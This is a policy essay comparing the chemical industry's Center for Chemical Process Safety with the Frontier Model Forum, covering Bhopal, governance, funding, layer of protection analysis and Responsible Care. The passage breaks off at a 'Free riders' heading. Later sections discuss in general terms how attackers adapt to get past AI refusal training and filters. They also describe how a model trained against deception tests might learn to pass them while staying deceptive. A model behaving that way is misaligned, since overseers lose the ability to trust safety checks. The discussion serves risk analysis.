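# Industry-funded process safety bodies as a model for AI safety guidance

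## The chemical industry's technical body and its AI counterpart

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) is a non-profit body through which companies that handle dangerous materials develop and publish advice on preventing catastrophic accidents. It is part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a professional society that founded it in 1985, a few months after a toxic gas release in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. CCPS cannot inspect plants, fine companies or shut anything down. Since 2023, leading AI developers have funded a similar body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which writes advice on the severe risks of the most capable AI models and also cannot compel anyone to follow it. Whether CCPS is a good model for AI depends on how much non-binding advice changed what chemical companies did, and on whether the same conditions hold among AI developers.

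### Bhopal and the founding of CCPS

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at Union Carbide India Limited's pesticide plant in Bhopal. The tank held methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Plants normally store it at or below freezing point. The US National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes how four safeguards failed. The tank had no refrigeration because the plant had moved the equipment elsewhere. The scrubber, which should have neutralised escaping vapour, was not running. The flare tower, which should have burned off what remained, was down for repairs to corroded pipes. The water curtain was corroded too, and too small for the release. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons of gas spread over the poor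 neighbourhoods around the plant. Nearly 3,800 residents died immediately. Estimates of the number who suffered serious illness, disability or early death run as high as 100,000 to 200,000.

Any one of these faults might have been survivable alone, which is why the National Research Council treats management flaws, more than the broken equipment, as a root cause. Managers had been slow to act on problems found in inspections. Staffing was thin and turnover was high. The local government knew of some of the dangers but hesitated to press a large employer. A plant of similar design in Institute, West Virginia, kept higher standards, but it also had a leak in 1985, of a different chemical, that put about 100 people in hospital.

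Process safety is the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes, as distinct from everyday injuries such as falls. Falls happen often enough for a company to count them and see whether its measures are helping. But a release like Bhopal's may never happen at a given plant, so engineers have to ask in advance how the equipment, chemistry or procedures might fail, and then keep every safeguard working even when nothing happens for years.

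According to CCPS's *2015 Annual Report* (2015), company leaders went to AIChE on 26 February 1985 and asked it to lead a joint effort to eliminate catastrophic accidents. CCPS dates its founding to 23 March, while AIChE's *CCPS Celebrates 40 Years at Global Congress on Process Safety* (2025) gives 25 March. The National Research Council reports that a task force met in March and proposed a programme, AIChE's council approved the new centre, and by September CCPS had a director, part-time consultants from industry and close to 40 charter companies. Its first book, on methods for evaluating hazards, came out soon afterwards.

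AIChE, which hosts CCPS, is a society of engineers, whereas a trade association's members are companies. It could lend the project its reputation for technical judgement, which was probably part of the attraction. The US government did not issue a standard specifically for process safety until 1992, so CCPS spent its first seven years writing advice in a field with few legal requirements.

### Regulators, self-regulators, trade associations and technical bodies

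Four kinds of organisation try to make dangerous industries safer, and they differ mainly in what they can do to a company that ignores them.

A regulator acts for the state and can enforce the law. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires plants with toxic or flammable substances to file a risk management plan and renew it every five years. Congress also set up the Chemical Safety Board in 1990, which investigates major accidents and explains their causes but does not punish anyone.

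A self-regulatory organisation, such as FINRA for US brokerage firms, belongs to the industry but sets rules for its members and can inspect or sanction them. A trade association exists to advance its members' business interests, and its work usually includes lobbying. It can make good conduct a condition of membership, so companies that misbehave risk expulsion.

A technical body writes guidance and spreads knowledge, but it does not inspect, license or punish. For example, a company can join CCPS, take its books and ignore them, and CCPS cannot penalize it.

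Responsible Care, the chemical trade associations' conduct programme, also dates from 1985 but works differently from CCPS. It covers health and the environment as well as safety, and it began with the Canadian producers' association before spreading to other countries. The National Research Council calls it voluntary, and no law requires it, but companies must sign up if they want to belong to a participating association. Much of the research on whether voluntary safety programmes work in the chemical industry is about Responsible Care, and its findings apply to CCPS only with caution because companies have different things at stake in the two.

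The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is harder to classify. It has the powers of a technical body and says it "does not engage in lobbying", but its legal form is closer to a trade association's. AIChE is a 501(c)(3) organisation under US tax law, the class that includes charities and educational bodies, while the FMF is a 501(c)(6). ProPublica's entry on another technology group, *Association For Competitive Technology*, describes that class as business leagues and chambers of commerce "created for the improvement of business conditions". The FMF's board also looks more like a trade association's than an engineering committee's. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and OpenAI's head of national security policy as board members.

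The FMF's technical advice may still be sound, since policy staff can commission good engineering and the working groups draw on specialists. But the FMF also represents its members jointly in Washington. By mid-2026 it had filed five public comments with government agencies and testified before a House subcommittee. Readers therefore have more reason to ask whose interests shaped its guidance than they would with a CCPS manual on hazard evaluation.

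Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three members of the AI industry's technical body, want a stronger one. They plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) modelled on FINRA, but its enforcement powers remain unsettled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum* reported that the four were among seven AI companies President Biden had met a week earlier to seek voluntary safeguards. No disaster prompted the new body. The chemical companies of 1985 were responding to thousands of deaths and had a detailed account of how each safeguard had failed, whereas the AI companies were responding to a political expectation and to harms that were still mostly forecasts.

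The FMF gives itself three mandates:

- to identify best practices and support the development of standards;
- to advance the science of AI safety and security;
- to help government, universities, civil society and industry share information.

The FMF concentrates on severe threats to public safety, chiefly the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or to mount advanced cyberattacks. Like process safety, which is separate from the prevention of everyday injuries, it deals with rare events that could cause very great harm. Others work on common problems such as biased answers and ordinary factual errors.

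The Frontier Model Forum's scope also changes over time, whereas the properties of a chemical such as methyl isocyanate stay the same. The term "frontier model" generally refers to one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. For membership, the Forum defines it more precisely as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore qualify without having the best model in the world, so the test admits more companies than a strict reading of "state of the art" would. A company that stops improving its models will eventually fail the test.

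The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its papers and announcements, records no later change in membership up to the summer of 2026. In November 2026 the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a scheme for grading jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. All of these companies except Meta supplied statements of support, which leaves slight doubt about Meta's membership but does not show that it has left.

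The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The applicant must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and disclose how it evaluates and reduces those risks. It must also have a review process that could delay or suspend a model's release, support outside research, and commit to at least three years of funding. CCPS's published terms cover dues and benefits and contain no comparable test of an applicant's safety record. The FMF can therefore refuse membership to a careless developer, a power CCPS lacks. The value of that power depends on how much the developer wants to join, and the criteria cover whether a review process exists, which is much easier to establish than whether it works.

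### Size, money and control

The two bodies differ far more in scale and composition than in powers.

| | CCPS | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | March 1985, after Bhopal | July 2023, after White House talks on voluntary safeguards |
| Members | About 300 | 6 |
| Countries | 49 | 1 (all six companies are American) |
| Income | No public figure; dues depend on sales for manufacturers, $8,200 a year for others | $2 million in FY2024, $3 million in FY2025 |
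| Governance | Board of company representatives and AIChE officers; every member has a seat on the steering committee | Board of company representatives |
| Output | More than 100 books, with shorter guides, courses, conferences and software | 18 issue briefs and 5 technical reports by July 2026, plus research grants |
| Powers over members' conduct | None | None, though it sets conditions for entry |

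CCPS's members now include oil, chemical, drug, food and mining companies in countries from Angola to Vietnam. Consultancies, insurers, equipment makers and government bodies can also join. By contrast, the FMF's first membership criterion excludes AI auditors and insurers because they do not build or deploy frontier models.

The FMF is small because of the scope it chose, not because technology companies are reluctant to join industry bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), reached 305 members within a year of its launch. Six companies can presumably agree on a text faster than 300 can. But the FMF's guidance reflects the experience of a handful of rich American developers, and no Chinese or European developer has been a member.

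Their finances are hard to compare because CCPS appears to publish no income figure, though it does publish how it sets dues. For a manufacturer, CCPS reviews the company's annual report, proposes dues based on its sales and settles the amount in discussion. Non-manufacturers, associations and government bodies pay a flat $8,200 a year. If all 300 members paid that, dues would total about $2.5 million. CCPS's actual income is probably higher, because large oil and chemical producers presumably pay much more and CCPS also sells books and courses, but how much higher is guesswork.

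The FMF's accounts are easier to follow. Its first tax return, a copy of which is in Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*, lists $2.0 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024. The FMF spent $1.03 million of that, about a fifth of it on legal fees. It did not hire its first employee below the executive director until March 2024. The following year it received $3 million from six companies, an average of $500,000 each, which is about sixty times CCPS's flat rate.

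Those averages suggest that the FMF depends more on each member than CCPS does. An engineering consultancy could leave CCPS with little effect on its budget, but the FMF would lose about a sixth of its income if one of its six members left, assuming they pay roughly equal shares. The three-year commitment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. No evidence has surfaced of a member using this leverage to weaken a document, but the FMF would risk losing income if it published advice that one of its members strongly disliked.

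A separate $12 million pool, the AI Safety Fund, pays outside researchers. Its money comes from the four founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) and several philanthropies. The FMF took over managing the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had run it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The FMF lists a first round of $4 million for 12 recipients and a second of more than $5.2 million for 11. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether a model can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. The fund is four times the FMF's annual revenue, which suggests that the science of measuring AI risks still has to be developed before anyone can write firm guidance on it.

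The companies that fund CCPS and the FMF also control them, but at CCPS a professional society, AIChE, has a say too. Each CCPS member company has at least one representative on the Technical Steering Committee, which chooses projects. A Governing Board that meets once a year sets strategy and approves the projects. AIChE's chief executive, its treasurer and two of its directors sit on that board. This provides less independence from industry than it suggests, because in 2025 two of the AIChE directors on the board came from Dow and Eastman, both large chemical companies. Even so, the FMF has no equivalent seats. Each of its voting members appoints one director, and no professional society, university or public body appoints any.

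The two bodies' guidance also reflects the age of their fields. CCPS describes its guidelines as "time-tested", which is reasonable after four decades of accident investigations. Of the FMF's 18 issue briefs, eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. These labels are honest, but they also allow a developer who ignores an FMF brief to argue, with some justification, that the FMF itself does not consider the matter settled.

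### Earlier attempts to borrow from other industries

People have long modeled new institutions on those in other fields. Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. SAFA's planners have taken their model from finance.

To inform AI standards in general, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called for case studies of standards that protect social welfare, whether governments imposed them or companies adopted them voluntarily. He paid for most of the work himself or through his project. In 2024 he released links to the studies he had permission to share, out of several dozen. Their subjects include nuclear safety and Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Karnofsky found the studies informative but published the list without adding his own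 conclusions.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of CCPS itself with an AI body. CCPS now lists "software and AI" among the industries whose process safety needs it addresses. But the AI sessions at its recent conferences were about using AI inside plants, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and did not cover the hazards of frontier models.

The comparison therefore has to rest on work about related programmes, above all Responsible Care and the self-regulatory organisations of other industries. Most of these could penalise their members in some way, which CCPS and the FMF cannot do. Any failure to change companies' behaviour is therefore a bad sign for CCPS and the FMF, while any success may have depended on powers they lack.

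## How the guidance is written and what it contains

CCPS and the FMF cannot force companies to do anything, so their influence depends heavily on what they write. Engineers are more likely to use a document if people they trust drafted it and it gives them specific things to do. CCPS has detailed drafting rules, and some of its methods produce numbers that a plant can compare with a target. The FMF discloses less about how it drafts, and AI safety does not yet have reliable numbers of that kind.

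### From proposal to print at CCPS

Ideas for CCPS books come from member companies, staff, committee members and existing project teams. A planning group of up to twenty people turns them into a list, weighing each idea's feasibility, rough cost and how much industry needs it. Under CCPS's *Bylaws of the Center for Chemical Process Safety* (2018), a proposed revision of its rules, the Technical Steering Committee then ranks the list by vote. Today the Governing Board gives final approval.

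The ranking matters because volunteers' time is limited. On a ballot for CCPS members (CCPS, 2019), most proposals competed for volunteers, while projects that staff could finish alone went to a separate yes-or-no vote. Accidents also add subjects to the list. During one investigation, the US Chemical Safety Board found too little up-to-date guidance on contract manufacturing, in which one company pays another to make its chemicals. CCPS responded by starting a new document to fill the gaps in its book from 2000.

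Each approved project gets its own subcommittee, with at least eight experts from companies that make or use chemicals and no more than one from each company. According to the draft bylaws, this is meant to provide breadth of experience and avoid a conflict of interest. Consultancies and other non-manufacturers can also join, but only up to a quarter of the number of manufacturers' experts, so a subcommittee with eight manufacturers' experts could add two others.

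CCPS estimates that a subcommittee member will spend four hours a month on a project, so eight members contribute 32 hours a month, less than one person's working week. That is too little to write a technical book quickly, so subcommittees often hire a contractor to write it. The members settle the outline, invite bids, choose the winner, and then review and edit each draft. Outside readers comment on the final version, and the subcommittee decides how to respond before the text goes to the publisher. A CCPS consultant attends throughout, partly to keep discussions between competitors within antitrust law.

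Consultancies have an interest in who wins the writing contract. Gokhale (2017), in *CCPS Projects Update*, told volunteers that non-manufacturing companies could not take part in selecting the contractor. The draft bylaws go further and require these companies' representatives to resign before the subcommittee starts assembling its request for bids. They may return once the contract is signed, but the winning bidder cannot sit on the team that supervises its work.

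AIChE owns the copyright, and the net income goes to CCPS. Members buy books at a discount, but the price can be a barrier for everyone else. One bookseller lists the e-book of CCPS's *Guidelines for Initiating Events and Independent Protection Layers* (2015) at €107.99. CCPS gives away some tools, including a spreadsheet for screening hazards.

The contributors to one CCPS book show how far this process reaches beyond industry. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) lists six primary authors. Five worked for or had come from chemical companies, including one retired from Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the Bhopal plant. The sixth worked for a consultancy. CCPS also thanks 37 peer reviewers, including engineers from Dow, DuPont, Chevron and ExxonMobil, an insurer's representative, and researchers from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO. At least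 five of the reviewers shared an employer with an author, and none came from a regulator, a trade union or a group representing people who live near plants.

That absence may matter less for a technical method than for a decision about how much risk the neighbours should bear. Still, CCPS's 2018 draft bylaws describe an Advisory Board that includes academics, government agencies and public interest groups. The Governing Board that CCPS listed for 2025 has no members from any of these groups.

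### Practices and standards

CCPS's publications vary widely in how specific they are. Its "Golden Rules" are flat prohibitions and instructions about particular hazards, such as never mixing two named substances. Its 1989 book on managing process safety set out a system of twelve elements, including incident investigation and process risk management, and left each company to work out the details. A guide in preparation collects success stories from member companies.

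In a 1990 account of CCPS, Carmody described its output as practices, "not standards". A standard sets requirements that an inspector or customer can check. For automatic shutdown systems, for example, the International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission write the standards, and CCPS writes books that help engineers apply them. The draft bylaws are worded more loosely, referring to procedures that "may be used" to design and operate plants safely.

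The difference partly reflects how much plants vary. A small drug factory that makes a new product every month and a refinery that runs continuously for years cannot sensibly follow the same detailed rule. Liability was probably another reason. The 2001 book disclaims any warranty that its content is correct and leaves the user with all legal responsibility, which would be awkward in a set of requirements. Because CCPS's members compete, an agreement among them on binding minimum terms would also need closer antitrust scrutiny than a book of advice.

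This looseness makes agreement easier but leaves outsiders with little to audit. A company can truthfully say that it follows CCPS guidance after adopting only the parts it likes. CCPS also tells members that laws and regulations may refer to its guidelines, so a company that helps draft voluntary guidance may be shaping a future legal requirement.

### How the FMF drafts

The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological risks included regular meetings of biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies. The experts discussed how someone might misuse a model, how to test for that danger, where to set thresholds and which safeguards to use. The meetings informed three issue briefs, published between December 2024 and May 2025. A separate series of technical reports, begun in April 2025, deals with putting developers' safety policies into practice. It covers capability assessments,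 risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments.

The Forum's annual report does not name the biosafety experts, describing them only as "internal and external". The 2001 CCPS book names its authors, so readers can look up their employers and judge which interests were represented. The Forum's report also does not explain who turned the discussions into text or whether one company could veto a sentence, and the Forum's list of publications contains no rulebook like CCPS's bylaws.

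Four of the six FMF board directors listed in the 2025 report, all but Microsoft's and Amazon's, have titles in policy or public affairs. This is some evidence that the companies see the FMF as part of their relations with governments, and the directors are well placed to steer it towards subjects that governments care about.

These directors do not necessarily write the briefs, just as CCPS's Governing Board does not write CCPS's books. It is harder for outsiders to tell who edits the biologists' text. If a brief recommends that developers consider a safeguard instead of telling them to use it, the weaker wording might come from a scientist who thinks the evidence is thin or from a policy team that does not want a regulator to quote a firmer recommendation back to it. Publishing the drafters' names and a summary of reviewers' comments would help readers tell which explanation is right.

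### Layer of protection analysis

A chemical plant usually has several safeguards against the same accident, such as an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. Engineers need to decide how many are enough. In the late 1980s the chemical trade association's Responsible Care code called for "sufficient layers of protection", but someone still had to decide what was sufficient. According to CCPS's 2001 book, "the loudness or persistence of an individual" occasionally settled the argument.

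Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) replaces some of that argument with arithmetic. Several companies independently developed versions of it in the 1990s and compared them at a CCPS conference in Atlanta in 1997. CCPS then assembled a team from twelve organisations, including Dow, DuPont, Shell and Union Carbide, "to tabulate and present industry practice".

An analyst takes one accident with one cause and estimates how often that cause occurs. Next comes a list of the safeguards that could each stop the accident alone, with an estimate for each of its probability of failure on demand: the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. The expected frequency of the accident is

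frequency of the initial fault × failure probability of each safeguard.

*Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from the consultancy Primatech, adds that the events must be independent of one another. The analyst then compares the result with the company's own limit for tolerable risk. *LOPA*, an introduction in AIChE's magazine CEP, describes the inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates, so the method can distinguish one accident in 1,000 years from one in 10,000, but not from one in 1,500.

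Suppose a control fault lets pressure build up in a tank once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm prompts an operator to intervene, but this fails 1 time in 10. A relief valve should then open, but it fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.01 gives 0.0001 accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. Across 1,000 such tanks, that is about one accident every ten years. If the company's target for each tank is one in 100,000 years, the risk is ten times too high. The company could add another independent safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or make the original fault ten times rarer.

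The answer depends heavily on whether the safeguards are as good, and as separate, as the analyst assumed:

| Situation | Accidents per year | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and relief valve perform as assumed | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| The company adds a third independent safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| No third safeguard, and the relief valve really fails 1 time in 10 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 1,000 years |
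| As in the row above, and the alarm relies on the sensor whose failure caused the fault | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 100 years |

The weaker rating for this relief valve came from a dispute about data. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that plants often fit isolation valves on either side of a relief valve so that maintenance crews can remove it. If someone leaves an isolation valve closed, the relief valve is useless. While CCPS was preparing its 2015 guideline, several companies shared their own studies. The relief valves themselves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time, but crews had left an isolation valve closed in about 1% to 4% of cases, even when it was tagged as locked open. The committee therefore told users to assume a failure rate of 1 in 10 for this arrangement. A site can claim a lower rate if independent audits find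 closed valves less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more reliable, such as a key system that prevents start-up until the path is open.

Dowell and Bridges were principal authors of the 2001 book and are now among the sharper critics of how people use it. They estimate that engineers have done several million of these analyses. Many users copy a failure rate from a handbook without checking that their own equipment achieves it, although a relief valve handling clean gas lasts much longer than one exposed to acid. Most companies that Dowell and Bridges deal with also have no programme for testing whether operators respond correctly to critical alarms. Some teams are too cautious and assume that a vessel will burst as soon as pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting, but Dowell and Bridges would not expect a catastrophic rupture below three or four times the vessel's maximum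 working pressure.

Bridges and his co-authors also argue that CCPS's 2015 guideline fails to make clear that the estimate for an automatic shutdown system should include human errors, such as leaving it switched off after a test. A system may perform a hundred times worse in a plant than an estimate based only on its instruments suggests. Bridges was the guideline's main author until 2012, so he knows the text well but may also regret how others finished it. He and his co-authors work for a consultancy that advises companies on these methods. AIChE nevertheless included the criticism in its own 2026 process safety congress, where the engineers who use the guideline could hear it.

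### What the FMF's guidance contains

The FMF has nothing equivalent to the tank calculation. Its publications mostly define terms, classify tests and safeguards, and describe what developers do. A December 2024 brief sorts biological safety tests by method and by subject. Another, from March 2025, proposes making some test results public, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping the rest within the company.

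*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief, comes closest to a decision rule. According to the Forum's summary, it presents an emerging industry consensus on the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". It also gives initial guidance on what evidence to use in deciding whether a model has reached that point.

This capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas the target for the tank concerns how often people get hurt. If a model crossed the threshold, its developer would know to look harder or add protection, but not how much protection is enough, which is what LOPA is used to determine. The technical reports on capability assessments (April 2025) and mitigations (June 2025) cover the danger and the safeguards, but a developer also needs a way to combine the two.

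Better tests of capability do not close this gap by themselves. The AI Safety Fund, which the FMF manages, funded about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons that follow the steps an attacker would have to take. Such a test can show which steps a model helps with. To calculate a yearly risk, someone would also have to estimate how many people are trying, how many would fail without the model, and how often the safeguards would stop them.

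### Why the multiplication fails for AI

A developer might use two safeguards against requests for help with a biological weapon. The model is trained to refuse, and a separate filter screens its answers. If the model fails to refuse 1 time in 10 and the filter fails 1 time in 100, multiplying the two rates, as in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), gives an estimate that 1 dangerous request in 1,000 would get through.

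The developer would first need good evidence for those two rates. About 300 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a safeguard fails less than 1 time in 100, and a developer can run far more tests on a filter than a refinery can on a relief valve. But the tests have to resemble real attacks. Testing a filter on a thousand plainly worded requests gives little evidence of whether it would catch one disguised as routine laboratory work. The other rate, how often capable people make serious attempts, is the equivalent of the tank's one fault in ten years, and no one has a reliable figure for it.

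The safeguards may also fail together. If the refusal training and the filter both rely on language models that learned from similar text, wording that gets past one may well get past the other. In the worst case, every request that gets past the filter also gets past the refusal training, so one in 100 succeeds instead of one in 1,000. With more safeguards, the estimate can be further off. Three that each fail 1 time in 10 should jointly fail 1 time in 1,000, but if they share a weakness, they can all fail together 1 time in 10. Process engineers look for this problem by tracing shared sensors, power supplies and work crews. If two safeguards share a component, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to switch from LOPA to a method that models the connection. For two AI safeguards, the shared part may be something both learned in training, which is much harder to find than a shared sensor or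 power supply.

Attackers make matters worse because they adapt to the safeguards, which pressure in a tank does not do. Even if each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each refusal, and someone who finds a method that works can publish it. The safeguards may then fail nearly 100% of the time against people who know the method, until the developer fixes the problem. Developers can limit the damage by closing suspicious accounts and updating filters within days, but because the system changes, a failure rate measured last month may no longer be accurate.

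### Attempts to import numerical risk limits

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to apply risk figures from older industries to AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) starts from limits that regulators already use. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

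With a limit of this kind, a company has to decide how much danger it will accept, and it has to do so before it has a finished product it wants to sell. That makes it harder to change the limit later. The company can also replace a safeguard with a better one without rewriting its policy. However, Koessler and colleagues note that AI risk estimates are highly unreliable, and that a strict limit would give developers a reason to produce low ones. They recommend using a risk limit to help decide where to set the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models until the estimates improve.

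In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' risk management, ask for more. They criticise developers' policies for not defining an acceptable level of risk. In their scheme, a developer first sets a limit, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then judge which tasks a model would have to master before it added significantly to that risk, and the model's score on those tasks serves as the warning signal. Each warning level has a matching requirement for safeguards, and if the developer cannot meet it, development stops until it can.

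This resembles LOPA because it ties the strength of the protection to the size of the danger. Its weak point is the link between test scores and real harm, which rests on expert opinion. Chemical engineers use judgement too, but they can check it against decades of records from valves and pumps. A 10% limit might look more reliable than the guesses behind it. The guesses would at least be written down, so other experts could challenge them one by one, which is difficult with a policy that only promises "enhanced safeguards".

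A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer reached a harsher conclusion in December 2025. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the highest risk refineries routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. Companies in mature industries tell decision-makers how much risk remains after all the safeguards, but the author knew of no major AI developer that had published such a figure. The author thinks superintelligent AI would very probably cause human extinction and wants an international ban on building it. Many experts think extinction is far less likely, but the missing figures are a problem on either view.

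The essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones, an engineering distinction that fits AI well. A flat tyre on a moving car is an evident failure because the driver notices at once, while a flat spare is a hidden failure that nobody notices until they need it. If a developer trains a model until it passes tests for deception, the model may become honest, or it may become better at recognising and passing the tests. In the second case, the training has turned an evident failure into a hidden one, and a LOPA-style calculation would give the developer credit for a safeguard that does not exist.

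Qualitative guidance is still useful. Most decisions in chemical plants are made without LOPA. Teams of engineers and operators usually walk through the process and judge each danger by experience. Bridges and colleagues, who have more reason than most to favour numbers, think these teams reach excellent judgements for most accident scenarios. The 2001 book also gave engineers a shared vocabulary, so that those at Dow and Shell meant the same thing by an independent safeguard. The FMF's classifications of tests and safeguards could give AI developers a shared vocabulary too, which any later measurement will need.

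The comparison is limited, though, because the plant team's judgement comes from years of watching similar equipment break, whereas AI developers are judging systems that change every few months and a kind of catastrophe that has not yet happened. CCPS has a similar problem with accidents that have very low probability and very high consequences, which it describes as much harder to manage than other process risks. It is assembling a team to write a book on them.

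### Do members just write down what they already do?

A sceptic might argue that authors whose employers pay for the guidance will settle on whatever those employers already do, because competitors on a committee can most safely agree on text that no member would have to spend money to follow. The FMF's descriptions of its own work give this some support. It presents its 2024 brief on security as a baseline account of how firms currently approach the subject, and its brief on disclosure as preliminary thinking across its members. CCPS's instruction to "tabulate and present industry practice" was hardly more ambitious.

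CCPS's drafting rules only partly prevent companies from shaping guidance to suit themselves. Allowing one seat per company stops Dow from writing a book that suits Dow, and excluding consultancies from contractor selection stops them from hiring themselves. But the eight manufacturers with seats may all prefer guidance that is cheaper to follow, and no rule about how many seats each one gets can balance an interest they share. Consultancies share an interest in methods complicated enough that clients need help with them. ABS Group's *Improving Process Safety Performance* advertises the firm's services under the line "We Wrote the Book".

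LOPA's origins show how hard it can be to separate good engineering from self-interest. Bridges and colleagues recall that some of its originators needed it as a defence against early standards. Those standards would have required expensive automatic shutdown systems wherever an accident could be severe enough, with little regard for existing safeguards. If those safeguards were adequate, the companies were right to resist buying equipment that added little, but the companies were also the ones deciding what was adequate.

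Industry texts can miss a danger entirely. On 7 February 2010, workers at the Kleen Energy power plant in Connecticut were clearing debris from pipes by blowing natural gas through them at high pressure. The gas ignited and killed six people. According to CSB's *The Importance of Industry Safety Guidelines, Codes, and Standards*, the relevant industry codes did not cover safe ways to clean fuel gas piping. This was a failure of standards bodies more broadly, and CCPS was not singled out. It could have been a simple oversight, but outsiders with no attachment to the usual method might have asked sooner why anyone was using flammable gas for the job.

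The argument for having companies write the guidance is that only they have the knowledge. They developed LOPA, and without their maintenance records its numbers would be guesses. The relief valve case is the best evidence that companies can write guidance that is inconvenient for them. Companies brought data to a CCPS committee showing that their own crews left the isolation valves next to relief valves closed. The committee then allowed plants only a tenth of the credit many had been claiming for a common safeguard. Some of those plants would have had to buy new equipment or pay for audits to get the credit back. A regulator working from published failure rates for relief valves would probably have missed the problem, because the weak part was the isolation valve.

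AI developers have a similar advantage over outsiders, since they see how people misuse their models and which safeguards fail. The FMF's use of outside biologists is likewise sensible, because people outside the companies have much of the knowledge about biological weapons. The CCPS committee's advice was persuasive, however, because companies had measured the same failure at several sites and shown the results to their competitors. For an FMF brief to be persuasive in the same way, the FMF's six members would have to show one another how often their safeguards fail.

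## Peer pressure among member companies

A company whose safeguards fail more often than its competitors' has a reason to keep its figures private. Chemical companies tried to make the embarrassment of a poor record a reason to improve, mainly through their trade associations' Responsible Care programme. Several groups of researchers have since studied what happened at Responsible Care members' plants, but nobody appears to have studied CCPS members in the same way.

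### How one company's accident hurts the others

In the early 1980s Dow Canada compared the opinions of people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the chemical industry. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) report in *Responsible Care* that Dow's president concluded that the good behaviour of the company's own plants was practically irrelevant. Dow could run them perfectly and still lose the public's trust because of an explosion at another company's plant.

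King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* measures the financial effect of this shared reputation. It covers 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and measures how the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved over the five days after each one. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the value of other companies in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the American launch of Responsible Care in late 1989, it took off about 1.1%, which gave chief executives a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety. After that the loss was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4%, averaged over the whole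 period.

Companies can press each other to improve only if they know which members are behind. Each year, American members of Responsible Care rated their own progress on its codes and sent the result to the trade association with the chief executive's signature. The ratings ran from 1 (no action) to 6 (practices in place and being reassessed). According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, chief executives of leading companies then pressed those of lagging companies at quarterly regional meetings. The Canadian association set up similar regional groups.

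Besides applying pressure, large companies showed smaller ones how to control their emissions, which made it cheaper to comply and harder to plead ignorance. The threat of expulsion was weak, however. Moffet and colleagues mention one Canadian company that the association asked to leave because it was not doing the public outreach the programme required. A board member of the American association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In *Responsible Care & Security Code*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI, von Knebel notes that the American association had expelled nobody for non-compliance by the early 2000s, but points out that this can mean either that the programme lacked effective enforcement or that everyone was complying.

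### Free riders

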